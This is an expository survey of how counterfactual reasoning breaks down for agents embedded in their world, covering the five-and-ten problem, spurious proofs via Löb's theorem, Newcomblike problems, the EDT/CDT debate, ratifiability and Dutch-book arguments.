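# Counterfactuals in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" and later work

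## Why is it hard for an agent inside its world to ask what would happen if it acted differently?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose. In most versions, the agent should, roughly, work out what would happen if it took each available action, then take the one with the best result. The agent will take only one action, so most of these claims about what would happen concern things that never happen. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals. An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given action, including one it will not take.

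Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018) is an informal survey of what goes wrong with this instruction, and with much else in the theory of rational action, when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. A paper version followed in 2019, and they substantially revised the whole work in August 2020. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists epsilon-exploration and Newcomblike problems, both discussed below, among the new material.

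"Embedded Agency" opens with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The second character, Emmy, is part of her environment, made of the same stuff as everything around her and much smaller than the whole. She can reason about her own workings, and so can other agents in her world. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded".

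Much of decision theory and artificial intelligence comes down to computing arg max f(a), the action a for which the function f gives the highest score. Alexei has such a function. The game takes button presses and returns pixels, so he can try every input in his head and compare the outputs. Emmy has no such function. She is part of her environment, so which action she takes is a fact about that environment. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) had already described the difficulty for a deterministic program running in a deterministic world. The program will do exactly one thing, so it is unclear what else it "could have" done, or what the world would look like if a deterministic part of it did something else.

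### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. It should take the $10. The puzzle is to write down a general method of reasoning that reliably leads the agent to take the $10 when it can also reason about itself.

The usual method is to compute, for each action, the utility the agent should expect given the information that it takes that action. This is the conditional expectation, written E(U | a). It rests on conditional probabilities, and these break down for an agent that already knows what it will do. If A is "I take the $10" and the agent is certain that A is false, then for any consequence B:

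P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0

An agent that knows which action it will take gets no answer when it asks what would happen if it took a different one. Standard Bayesian agents can hardly avoid this problem. They assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so one that knows its own source code also knows its own action.

An agent that works by proof avoids the division by zero but has a worse problem. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing it, and Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, wrote it up in the form that Demski and Garrabrant cite. Demski and Garrabrant's own version has two short programs. The universe program runs the agent and pays 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if it returns 5. The agent program has the source code of both. It searches at length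 for proofs, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms of arithmetic), of sentences of the form "if I return 5 the universe pays x, and if I return 10 the universe pays y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

Given enough time to search, the agent always returns 5, even though its default of 10 seems to bias it towards the right answer.

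The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect a formal system to be able to vouch for itself, sentence by sentence: if this is provable, then it is true. Löb showed that the system can prove that about a sentence only when it can prove the sentence itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the sentence "if I return 5 the universe pays 5, and if I return 10 the universe pays 0".

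1. Suppose that P has a proof. With enough time the agent finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and returns 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so "if I return 5 the universe pays 5" is true.
3. The agent does not return 10, so "if I return 10 the universe pays 0" is true as well. In standard logic an if-then sentence with a false "if" clause is true whatever comes after the "then".
4. Hence a proof of P would make P true. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing beyond the two programs' source code, so the formal system can carry them out for itself.
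5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

No step in this reasoning contains a mistake. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, which is vacuously true because it doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent finds the proof by searching longer. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a wrong judgment about an action that holds up only because it stops the agent from taking that action.

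Readers of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the instalment of the original series on this subject, asked why the mirror-image argument doesn't prove that the agent takes the $10. Demski replied that the agent's code treats the two options differently. It returns 5 if it finds a proof favouring 5, and returns 10 only if it finds no such proof. Commenters worked out that, to run the argument the other way, the formal system would have to prove that it will never prove the opposite, which it can't do because it can't guarantee its own consistency. Demski added that any theorem prover has to search in some order, so a designer could build in a similar bias without noticing. He also said that someone had once seriously proposed an agent much like this one.

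This failure affects agents that compare actions. Fallenstein pointed out that it doesn't affect a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action it can prove will reach a fixed threshold. A satisficer needs a theorem only about the action it ends up taking, and the "if" clause is true for that action. An agent that leaves a fallback option only when it can prove another action is better is still vulnerable, because it must assign a value to the fallback it is about to abandon.

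A comment on the post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* says the trouble arises only because people use the logician's "if" as a counterfactual "if", and that nobody should be surprised this has limits. That seems right as a diagnosis of the proof above, but it leaves open what to use instead. The obvious replacement, conditional probability, gives 0/0. Any replacement must also handle "if" clauses that are logically impossible. For a fixed program that returns 5, "this program returns 10" is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 3. A counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterlogical, and Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals cannot handle them. An account based on the nearest possible world where the "if" clause holds fails because there is no such world.

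### Attempted repairs

One repair is to have the agent look for short proofs first and act on whatever it finds. This works in the simple version of the problem, where it is easy to prove that returning 10 yields 10. It can fail if the universe program is replaced with a convoluted one that provably does the same thing. A genuine proof must then work through the convolutions, but a spurious one can skip them because it relies on the agent not taking the action. The spurious proof hardly gets longer as the universe gets harder to predict, so at some point it becomes the shortest.

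Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) studies agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. It shows that their choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the payoff the agent happens to look for first for that action.

The problem remains even if an agent is uncertain of its own behaviour. Such uncertainty is another commonly suggested solution, since even an agent that knows its source code perfectly can't rule out a hardware failure. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why it doesn't help. First, an agent that is 95 percent sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole spurious argument within that 95 percent. Second, a little uncertainty avoids division by zero in the conditional expectation, but doesn't make the result sensible. Their example is an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a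 cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane, with all sorts of bad consequences. So "if I go right, things go badly" is true. If the agent always goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake, whatever lies down the right-hand path. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, only the cosmic ray would make the agent take the best action, so the agent regards taking that action as a sign that it needs resetting.

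Neither agent has experience of the other option. Epsilon-exploration provides it by making the agent take every action with at least some small probability, epsilon. Over enough similar problems, the agent learns what the $10 is worth. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, because otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. One way to ensure this is a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

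*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes a similar rule for proof-based agents, called "playing chicken with the universe", which Slepnev developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it immediately takes that action. Suppose the system proved that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0. The system also proves from the universe's code that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 10. It therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule then makes the agent take the $10, which means the system has proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, this spurious proof cannot exist.

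Playing chicken solves the problem as posed, but the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also found it unclear whether an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule, or how to extend the rule to probabilities. Yet for the agents in Benson-Tilsen's paper, the only search orders that guarantee the best action are those that amount to playing chicken.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a neater design, which runs through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to one. It evaluates its own options correctly for much the same reason: if it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and it would take it. But the same procedure can fail when it evaluates the options of another program. If a program always outputs "Low", and "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low"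 1, the procedure may return "Med" as the best output. The program provably never outputs "Med", so "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is a theorem. The design keeps the agent from misjudging its own choices, but it doesn't define what the counterfactual means. Demski, in the comments to *Decision Theory*, called this approach "a pretty good tool" for proof-based agents, while noting that it fails badly on another puzzle, Troll Bridge.

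Exploration is also dangerous. Garrabrant pointed out in the same comments that an agent with no way to reset will sooner or later explore its way into something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. A subtler problem is that exploring shows the agent what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*. For example, an epsilon-explorer might apply for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a superb judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants somebody who would not steal even when they could get away with it. Stealing as a rare random experiment might be very profitable, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. An agent that learned about theft only from such experiments could wrongly conclude that it should steal habitually, which would lose it the job.

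So an agent may never learn realistic counterfactuals without exploring, and it will still get some of them wrong even if it explores.

### Predictors and copies

The security guard's trouble comes from the interviewer, a part of the environment that contains a good model of the agent. Decision problems in which something else in the world predicts, copies or resembles the agent are called Newcomblike, after a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a version of it in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

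Two standard theories lead to opposite choices. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, E(U | a). Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expectation is $990,000. Given that it takes both, the probability is 0.01 and the expectation is $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of taking the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, E(U | do(a)), which is the utility expected if a were brought about. In CDT's usual form, "brought about" refers to physical causation. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now changes that. If q is the probability that the box is full, one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. An agent following CDT therefore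 takes both, and typically leaves with $1,000.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure but no predictor. An agent and her exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, because it earns the agent $1,000 more whatever her twin does. EDT recommends cooperating, because her twin will do whatever she does.

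Philosophers have argued about Newcomblike problems for decades, and many hold that taking both boxes is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem. These problems matter to Demski and Garrabrant because they arise naturally for Emmy, who is smaller than her world and so may share it with copies of her and things that model her. They describe the five-and-ten problem as one of cutting a you-shaped piece out of the world, so that the rest can be a function of what you do. In a Newcomblike problem there are several roughly you-shaped pieces, and it isn't clear how many to cut out. Perhaps an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its control, with control dropping off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but Demski and Garrabrant don't explain how this would work.

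### Choosing before looking

A predictor might also tell the agent its prediction. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, an accurate predictor can't announce any prediction. If the agent would fulfill some predictions after hearing them, the predictor can steer it by choosing which of those to announce. The outcome therefore depends on how the agent would respond to every possible announcement, including those it never hears. This introduces a second kind of counterfactual, the observation counterfactual, which describes what the world would be like if the agent had observed something else.

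Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a card game. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice, then states his probability p that the card is High, under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Alice loses p² dollars. Suppose she draws Low. Showing the card brings p to 0 and costs her nothing, so showing it looks like the obvious choice. But if Alice always shows Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, and she loses a dollar whenever she draws High. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always ½ and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to hiding the card. But once she has drawn Low, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents, and hiding Low cards only benefits her in the case where she draws High.

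An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes that payment. The agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations, then follows that policy. UDT also does well on Newcomblike problems.

To choose a policy before any observation, the earlier self has to weigh every situation that might come up, which requires a prior probability distribution that already contains all of them. One reader of *Decision Theory* asked why an agent couldn't just resolve to follow UDT and work out the details when a problem arrived. Demski answered that the agent would still need a specific, written-down prior to work them out. Emmy can't have a prior that covers everything, because she is smaller than the world it would have to describe. She will think of possibilities that never occurred to her earlier self, and her earlier self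 will have no policy for them.

### The view from outside

Oddly, the right answers seem obvious even though the formal methods fail so easily. Anybody can say that if the agent took the $10, it would get $10.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the question seems easy to us because we are standing outside the problem. To pose the five-and-ten problem, they first described a universe and then supplied an agent to put in it. When that agent did badly, they could consider another. To swap agents, they must already have divided the world into an agent and a universe with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work!" From inside, the agent cannot observe that its world is a function of its action. CDT needs the same division. In the formal version that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, the agent's action is a single node in a causal diagram, which the theory detaches from its causes and sets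 by hand. A sufficiently detailed description of the world contains transistors or neurons but no such node. Demski conceded in the comments that an agent able to draw a boundary around itself would have no five-and-ten problem, but the aim was to do decision theory without assuming that boundary.

If we choose the cut ourselves, there may be no correct counterfactuals to find, only ones that an agent makes up. Demski and Garrabrant take this possibility seriously, and in 2021 Demski came to defend a version of it in which counterfactuals are subjective but constrained. In *Embedded Agency* they argue that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't by itself remove the puzzle: "There is *something* intelligent agents do, in the real world, to make decisions." Offered a choice between $5 and $10, people take the $10. If someone who knows she will take the $10 tries to imagine taking the $5,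 she may come up with something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This does her no harm, because the absurd belief is about the worse option. But a formal agent can take the $5, knowing that it does, because it has an equally absurd belief about what would happen if it took the $10. People hardly ever seem to make this mistake, and nobody had managed to write down how they avoid it.

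## When should an agent separate what its action causes from what its action reveals?

Newcomb's problem is awkward for causal decision theory (CDT) because agents who follow CDT usually leave with $1,000. CDT's defenders have often relied on another case, the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Once we know whether someone has the lesion, learning whether they smoke doesn't change our estimate of their risk. Someone who prefers smoking to not smoking, with or without cancer, is deciding whether to smoke.

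In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless and enjoyable. Causal decision theory (CDT) in its usual sense, where counterfactuals follow physical causation, recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't affect whether the agent has the lesion. Evidential decision theory (EDT) seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is a sign of the lesion, which lowers the expected utility conditional on smoking. The philosopher David Lewis called this an "irrational policy of managing the news".

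Defenders of EDT usually reply with the tickle defence. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving. An agent who notices the craving (the "tickle") already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces the general version to the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. In this version, any cause of a rational person's choice must work through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows those, she learns nothing more about the causes from the choice. Lewis granted that this works for a fully rational agent, but he thought decision theory should also guide people who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act.

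Fallenstein was uncomfortable with the smoking lesion for a similar reason: an AI system would know its own utility function, and so would know whether it valued smoking. Demski argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) that the problem is ill-posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often than others, but if everyone follows EDT, they all decline to smoke, and the correlation that gave them a reason to decline disappears. Someone in the forum discussion *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* raised a related worry that if the lesion interferes with reasoning, the agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies it is supposed to choose between.

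### Robots that don't know what they like

A steelman is the strongest version of an argument. Demski suspected that agents never really need counterfactuals, and that EDT would give the right answer everywhere if the agent chose its policy updatelessly, before making any observations. In the Steelman, he tried to find a case against this.

A factory has made equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers get +10 from smoking, and the others get −1, the cost of buying something to smoke. Every robot assigns −100 to being destroyed. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes.

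| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | +10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all this, but they don't know which kind they are. Each has a module that holds its beliefs and a separate module that combines those beliefs with its utility function to score the options. The belief module has no access to the utility function or the scoring. A robot therefore uses its preferences in every decision but can learn about them only from its actions, which rules out the tickle defence.

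A smoke-lover that follows CDT puts its chance of destruction at one half, whatever it does:

smoke: ½ × (−90) + ½ × 10 = −40

abstain: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 0 = −50

So it smokes.

For robots that follow EDT, the answer depends on how other robots behave. Suppose they all use epsilon-exploration, so that each smokes with at least some tiny probability ε. The robots that don't like smoking never go above this minimum. If smoke-lovers didn't either, smoking would carry no news, and a smoke-lover would compare −40 with −50 and smoke. But if smoke-lovers smoked often, smoking would be almost certain proof of being on the hunter's list, worth about −90, and they would stop. They settle in between. Let smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the exploration rate. A robot that smokes is then a smoke-lover with probability k/(k + 1), while a robot that abstains is one with probability of about ½. For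 a smoke-lover:

smoke: 10 − 100 × k/(k + 1)

abstain: −50

These are equal when k = 1.5. Smoke-lovers then smoke 1.5 times as often as they would from exploration alone, which is still almost never, and both options look worth −50.

A commenter worked out the general case, in which a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers. When n is below 0.9, k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²). When n is above 0.9, abstaining is also such bad news that smoke-lovers smoke with a substantial probability, 10 − 9/n.

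The EDT robots gain nothing by being reluctant to smoke. The hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so one that smokes ends up with −90 and one that abstains ends up with −100. Demski says that choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because the robot has no useful earlier point at which it knew less.

Demski admitted that this is a bad way to build an agent, though he thought it a fair model of one way in which people fail to know their own values. Getting the same result from a better design proved hard. One commenter imagined an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent can first give up 10 to run a calculation that will move its estimated chance of success from 50 percent to either 1 or 99 percent. The commenter argued that an EDT agent couldn't settle on always running the calculation. If it did, seeing itself attempt the mission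 would be evidence that the calculation had come out well, so attempting the mission without the calculation would look even better. The agent would probably run the calculation most of the time but sometimes skip it and attempt the mission anyway. Demski replied that EDT "isn't nearly this bad", because the agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the calculation. The commenter then conceded that the example mostly showed how badly designed an agent has to be before CDT and EDT differ.

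### The same ignorance turned against CDT

In the comments, Johannes Treutlein kept the robots' self-ignorance but changed the payoffs. These robots don't care whether they live. A smoke-lover enjoys smoking but later falls terribly ill, so smoking is worth +10 if the hunter kills it before the illness and −90 otherwise. The other robots get −100 from smoking either way, and every robot gets 0 from abstaining.

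A CDT smoke-lover again gives itself an even chance of being on the list. It values smoking at ½ × 10 + ½ × (−90) = −40, and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that the other kind of robot would never smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover. The hunter would then spare it, and smoking is worth about +10. It smokes, and since it really is a smoke-lover, it gets the +10. This result depends on the other kind almost never smoking compared with smoke-lovers. If both kinds smoked only when exploring, smoking would reveal nothing about which kind a robot was, and EDT would also value smoking at −40.

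Another commenter thought CDT gets this case right, and to show why, retold it with a magic sword that guides good people to heroic deeds and curses evil people with a lifelong itch. In this version, nobody knows for certain whether they are good or evil. Someone who is secretly good but believes most people are evil would be foolish to pick up the sword. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that they are good, but the problem rules out such extra information.

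Treutlein's explanation was that the robots calculate utility inconsistently. A smoke-lover considers that it might be the other kind of robot, but still evaluates that case with a smoke-lover's utilities. If both kinds used each kind's own utilities for that kind's case, they would get the same totals and act alike, so their actions wouldn't reveal which kind they were. This seems the best account of why both examples feel rigged, but it leaves open what an agent should do if it can't change such a design.

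Anthony DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) objects that this whole debate fits theories to verdicts people already hold. DiGiovanni's example is the Steelman's opening, where Demski says CDT solves the new problem "correctly". A strong feeling that the agent should smoke is only a claim that there are good reasons to smoke, so it can't add support to those reasons. The reason behind the feeling seems to be that decisions aren't about managing the news. But most people who accept this also want to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which looks a lot like managing the news. DiGiovanni would therefore judge the reasons directly and use the cases only to find them. The sword exchange supports this criticism, since two careful people reached opposite verdicts on nearly the same payoffs. The criticism applies less to Demski's next step, where he tried to say what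 each theory gets wrong.

### Keeping the evidence without mistaking it for influence

Demski said that Treutlein's comment and other considerations had almost persuaded him to give up on CDT. He used another case to explain what was wrong with each theory. An absent-minded football fan can never remember which team they support, but they know that when they buy a team's merchandise, they almost always pick the right team on impulse. They love their own team's merchandise and hate any other team's. The fan has to decide whether to buy one of the mugs in front of them.

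On EDT, the fan should buy a mug, because buying it is good evidence that it is the right one. CDT treats the favourite team as a hidden cause of the choice and ignores what the choice reveals about it. With four equally likely teams, each mug has a one-in-four chance of being right, so a fan following CDT buys nothing. Demski had himself complained about ill-posed problems, so he added that the fan's decision procedure gives a tiny bonus to the favourite team's mug. This breaks the tie and makes the fan's impulse reliable.

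Demski thought that EDT wrongly treats evidence as influence, and that CDT wrongly discards the evidence along with the influence. He wanted a rule that kept the evidence from the agent's actual action and held it fixed while comparing that action with the others. His first attempt, in the comments on the Steelman, scored each of two actions by how much better it does than the other, given what choosing it would reveal. Treutlein showed that this rule still favours abstaining in his variant, where abstaining scores at least 40 and smoking only 10.

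The next attempt was to choose the action that is causally best given that you chose it. If a* is the chosen action, then:

a* ∈ arg max E*(U | do(a))

Here E* is the expectation after the agent updates on having chosen a*. In the original robot problem, smoke-lovers must now smoke, because whichever choice they learn they made, the hunter's list stays the same and smoking is worth 10 more.

Demski then recognised this rule as ratifiability, which Jeffrey had introduced to make EDT agree with CDT in problems like Newcomb's. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) gives a formal definition that matches Demski's rule. It also points out that once the agent has updated on choosing an action, the causal value of that action equals its ordinary conditional expectation. So EDT values the chosen action correctly, and differs from ratifiability in how it values the alternatives.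 In a population of robots where smoke-lovers smoke and the others don't, both methods value a smoke-lover's smoking at −90. EDT compares this with 0 for abstaining, as if abstaining would take the robot off the list. Ratifiability compares it with −100, the value of abstaining for a robot that is on the list.

The rule often allows several answers. In Treutlein's variant, a smoke-lover that expects to smoke knows the hunter will destroy it, so it is happy to smoke. One that expects to abstain doesn't know whether the hunter will destroy it, and is right to find smoking too risky. For the football fan, every mug is ratifiable and so is buying nothing. Skyrms gives a clearer case, the Nice Demon, who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If the prediction is right, the agent gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, and if it is wrong the agent gets nothing. An agent convinced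 that it will take the first act has every reason to take it, and so gets 1 rather than 2.

Picking the ratifiable action with the highest conditional expectation would solve the Nice Demon problem but bring back EDT's original mistake. Demski imagined a robot in Treutlein's variant that also assigns −1,000 to being a smoke-lover. If it expects to smoke, it knows it is a smoke-lover and expects about −990. If it expects to abstain, it remains unsure and expects about −500. It would therefore abstain to stay unsure, although abstaining doesn't change whether it is a smoke-lover. Demski found no good general way to choose among the ratifiable actions.

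In other problems no action is ratifiable. In matching pennies, the agent and an opponent each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. If the opponent is good at predicting the agent, then an agent that learns it will show heads would rather show tails, and vice versa. Demski adopted the game theorists' solution of mixed strategies, in which a player picks probabilities and lets chance choose the action. The agent must now be content with its probabilities once it knows them, and a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that some such probabilities exist. In matching pennies they are 50–50. Skyrms had warned that this remedy isn't always available, because randomising may make the agent worse off or the opponent may be able to predict the random outcome.

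### What self-knowledge does to EDT

Moving to mixed strategies had the side effect of making EDT agents choose as CDT advises in some problems, which Demski came to think more important than the rule. Suppose an EDT agent already knows its own policy, including how often it explores. It faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who also knows the policy but can't foresee the random numbers that trigger exploration. If the agent's policy is to take both boxes almost always, it can still consider what happens when it takes one, because it occasionally does. But it does so only because of a random number that the predictor couldn't see, so taking one box is no evidence about whether the million is there. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better, and the agent takes both. For the same reason, it defects against a twin whose random numbers differ from its own.

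*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, which Demski posted in October 2017, turns this into a theorem. He represents a decision problem as a causal diagram. To evaluate an action, CDT cuts the links running into it from its causes and then conditions on the action, while EDT conditions without cutting. The results can differ only if the action is evidence about some cause that the agent hasn't observed. Demski then makes these assumptions:

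1. Each agent gives more than the minimum probability only to actions that score highest on its own theory.
2. Every action has at least a small probability, so that the conditional expectations exist.
3. The agent knows which mixed strategy it has chosen.
4. That mixed strategy is the only direct cause of the action.

Because the agent knows its mixed strategy and nothing else directly affects its action, the action gives it no further evidence about the hidden causes. Cutting the links therefore makes no difference, and CDT and EDT allow exactly the same choices. This result holds approximately when the agent knows its strategy only roughly.

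This argument is the tickle defence with knowledge of one's own policy in place of the craving. It no longer matters what the hidden cause is or whether anyone could feel it. The argument relies most on the fourth assumption, that nothing else in the world influences the agent's dice. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski called this the hardest of the remaining assumptions to accept.

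Huttegger reached a similar result by modelling deliberation as a process in time. Skyrms had found that an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem can get stuck. As it becomes surer of taking one box, its choice becomes weaker evidence about the prediction, so taking both starts to look better. When it becomes less sure, the correlation returns. Huttegger's agent keeps examining its own attitudes even when the options look equally good, until its choice provides no further evidence about the prediction, and it ends up taking both boxes. The argument can fail if the agent believes that something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice, and that the predictor knows about this influence but the agent doesn't.

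Demski concluded that an agent with enough self-knowledge has basically one notion of counterfactual available, which CDT and EDT both lead to. This notion isn't very attractive, since it leads the agent to take both boxes when the predictor is imperfect and to defect against its twin. He thought better results in these problems would have to come from elsewhere, such as updateless reasoning or bargaining.

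### When the predictor can foresee the dice

CDT and EDT stop agreeing if a predictor can foresee even the agent's random choices. In the standard example, Death in Damascus, a man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and he can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where the man will be. If the man follows CDT, whichever city he expects to be in, the other looks safe. His only ratifiable plan is to flee with probability one half, as though Death might guess wrong. If he follows EDT, he expects to die in either city, so he stays home if the journey costs anything. The two theories also disagree in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where CDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one.

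Demski responded by questioning the causal diagram. He proposed the Law of Logical Causality for agents whose choices are ratifiable. Under this law, if conditioning on an event changes the probability the agent assigns to its own action, the agent must treat that event as causally downstream of the action. The agent then treats Death's location and the perfect predictor's forecast as effects of its choice, even though they come earlier in time. A CDT agent that uses this diagram takes one box, but it follows CDT only in Demski's broad sense, in which counterfactuals need not match physical causation.

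Under the law, something can correlate with the action without being an effect of it. An agent that already knows its decision learns nothing more about that decision from finding out whether it has the lesion, so the lesion can remain a cause. If the lesion instead disturbed the action after the decision, like a trembling hand, it might have to count as an effect.

Demski called the Law of Logical Causality rough, and accepted in the comments that it seems to give bad results in the Troll Bridge puzzle. XOR blackmail, devised by Fallenstein and Soares, is a harder case for the whole approach. An agent that plays the stock market thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether the scandal is real, then sends a letter demanding money only if either the scandal is real or the agent will pay, but not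 both. Once the agent has the letter, paying would prove that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays, even though the payment does nothing to prevent one. Taken literally, the law would make the scandal an effect of refusing to pay, so a CDT agent would pay too.

Demski later added a note to the October 2017 post saying that a discussion of XOR blackmail had made him much less optimistic about the post's general argument. He had been ready to say that if an agent can't discover a causal relation by experiment, there is no good account of where it comes from. But people have a clear sense of what causes what in XOR blackmail, and it differs from anything an exploring EDT agent would learn. "I still have no idea where that notion of causality comes from", he wrote, "or whether to trust it".

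## Does an agent lose money if its counterfactuals differ from its conditional expectations?

Demski's 2017 theorem gives conditions under which an agent's causal and conditional expectations are equal, but it doesn't show what goes wrong for an agent whose expectations differ. A traditional test of whether an agent's beliefs are consistent is the Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. Demski has twice tried to construct a Dutch book against agents whose causal and conditional expectations differ.

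Below, edt(a) means the conditional expectation E(U | a), and cdt(a) means the counterfactual expectation E(U | do(a)). In his argument, Demski again uses "CDT" in his broad sense, which allows any kind of counterfactual.

His first attempt, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), uses Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent flees with probability one half and gives itself an even chance of escape. A bookie lets the agent add a side bet to its choice, which costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent accepts because the bet is worth 1.5 by its causal expectations. After acting, it returns to its ordinary beliefs and is sure that Death is waiting. The bookie then offers it 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if it survives, and it accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so the agent has lost 0.5. The agent can foresee this, but the bookie will make the second offer whether or not the agent takes the first,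 so the first bet still looks like a gain.

A commenter called Diffractor tried this on the agent that goes right only if a cosmic ray hits it. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right is worth −10, and a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. Then cdt(right) is −10 and edt(right) is −1,010. To exploit the difference, the bookie must offer a side bet generous enough to make going right the agent's best option. But then going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the difference disappears. Demski answered by reversing the order, so that the agent bets before deciding and gives up the bet while deciding. In *When is CDT Dutch bookable* he asked what a general version would have to assume. His revised argument of 2020 uses the reversed order and replaces the first one.

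### Buying the bet and selling it back

Suppose an agent thinks it will take action a with probability 0.2, and that edt(a) = 10 while cdt(a) = 4.

1. Just before the decision, the bookie offers a bet that pays U − 4 if the agent takes a, and nothing otherwise. (If U comes out below 4, the agent pays the difference.) The agent isn't choosing an action yet, so it uses its ordinary beliefs. The bet is worth 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2, and the agent buys it for 1.
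2. While the agent is deciding, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for 0.5. Each action now comes in two versions, with the sale and without it. When the agent considers a, it uses cdt(a), so the bet is worth 4 − 4 = 0. When it considers any other action, the bet is void and again worth 0. Selling therefore improves every option by 0.5.
3. The agent sells. It has paid 1, received 0.5 and no longer holds a bet, so it is down 0.5 whatever it does.

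The 4 in the bet is cdt(a), so the bet looks worthless to the agent when it decides. If cdt(a) were above edt(a), the bookie would instead offer a bet paying cdt(a) − U. In general, the bet is worth P(a) × |edt(a) − cdt(a)| to the agent before the decision. The bookie charges less than that, then buys the bet back for less than it charged.

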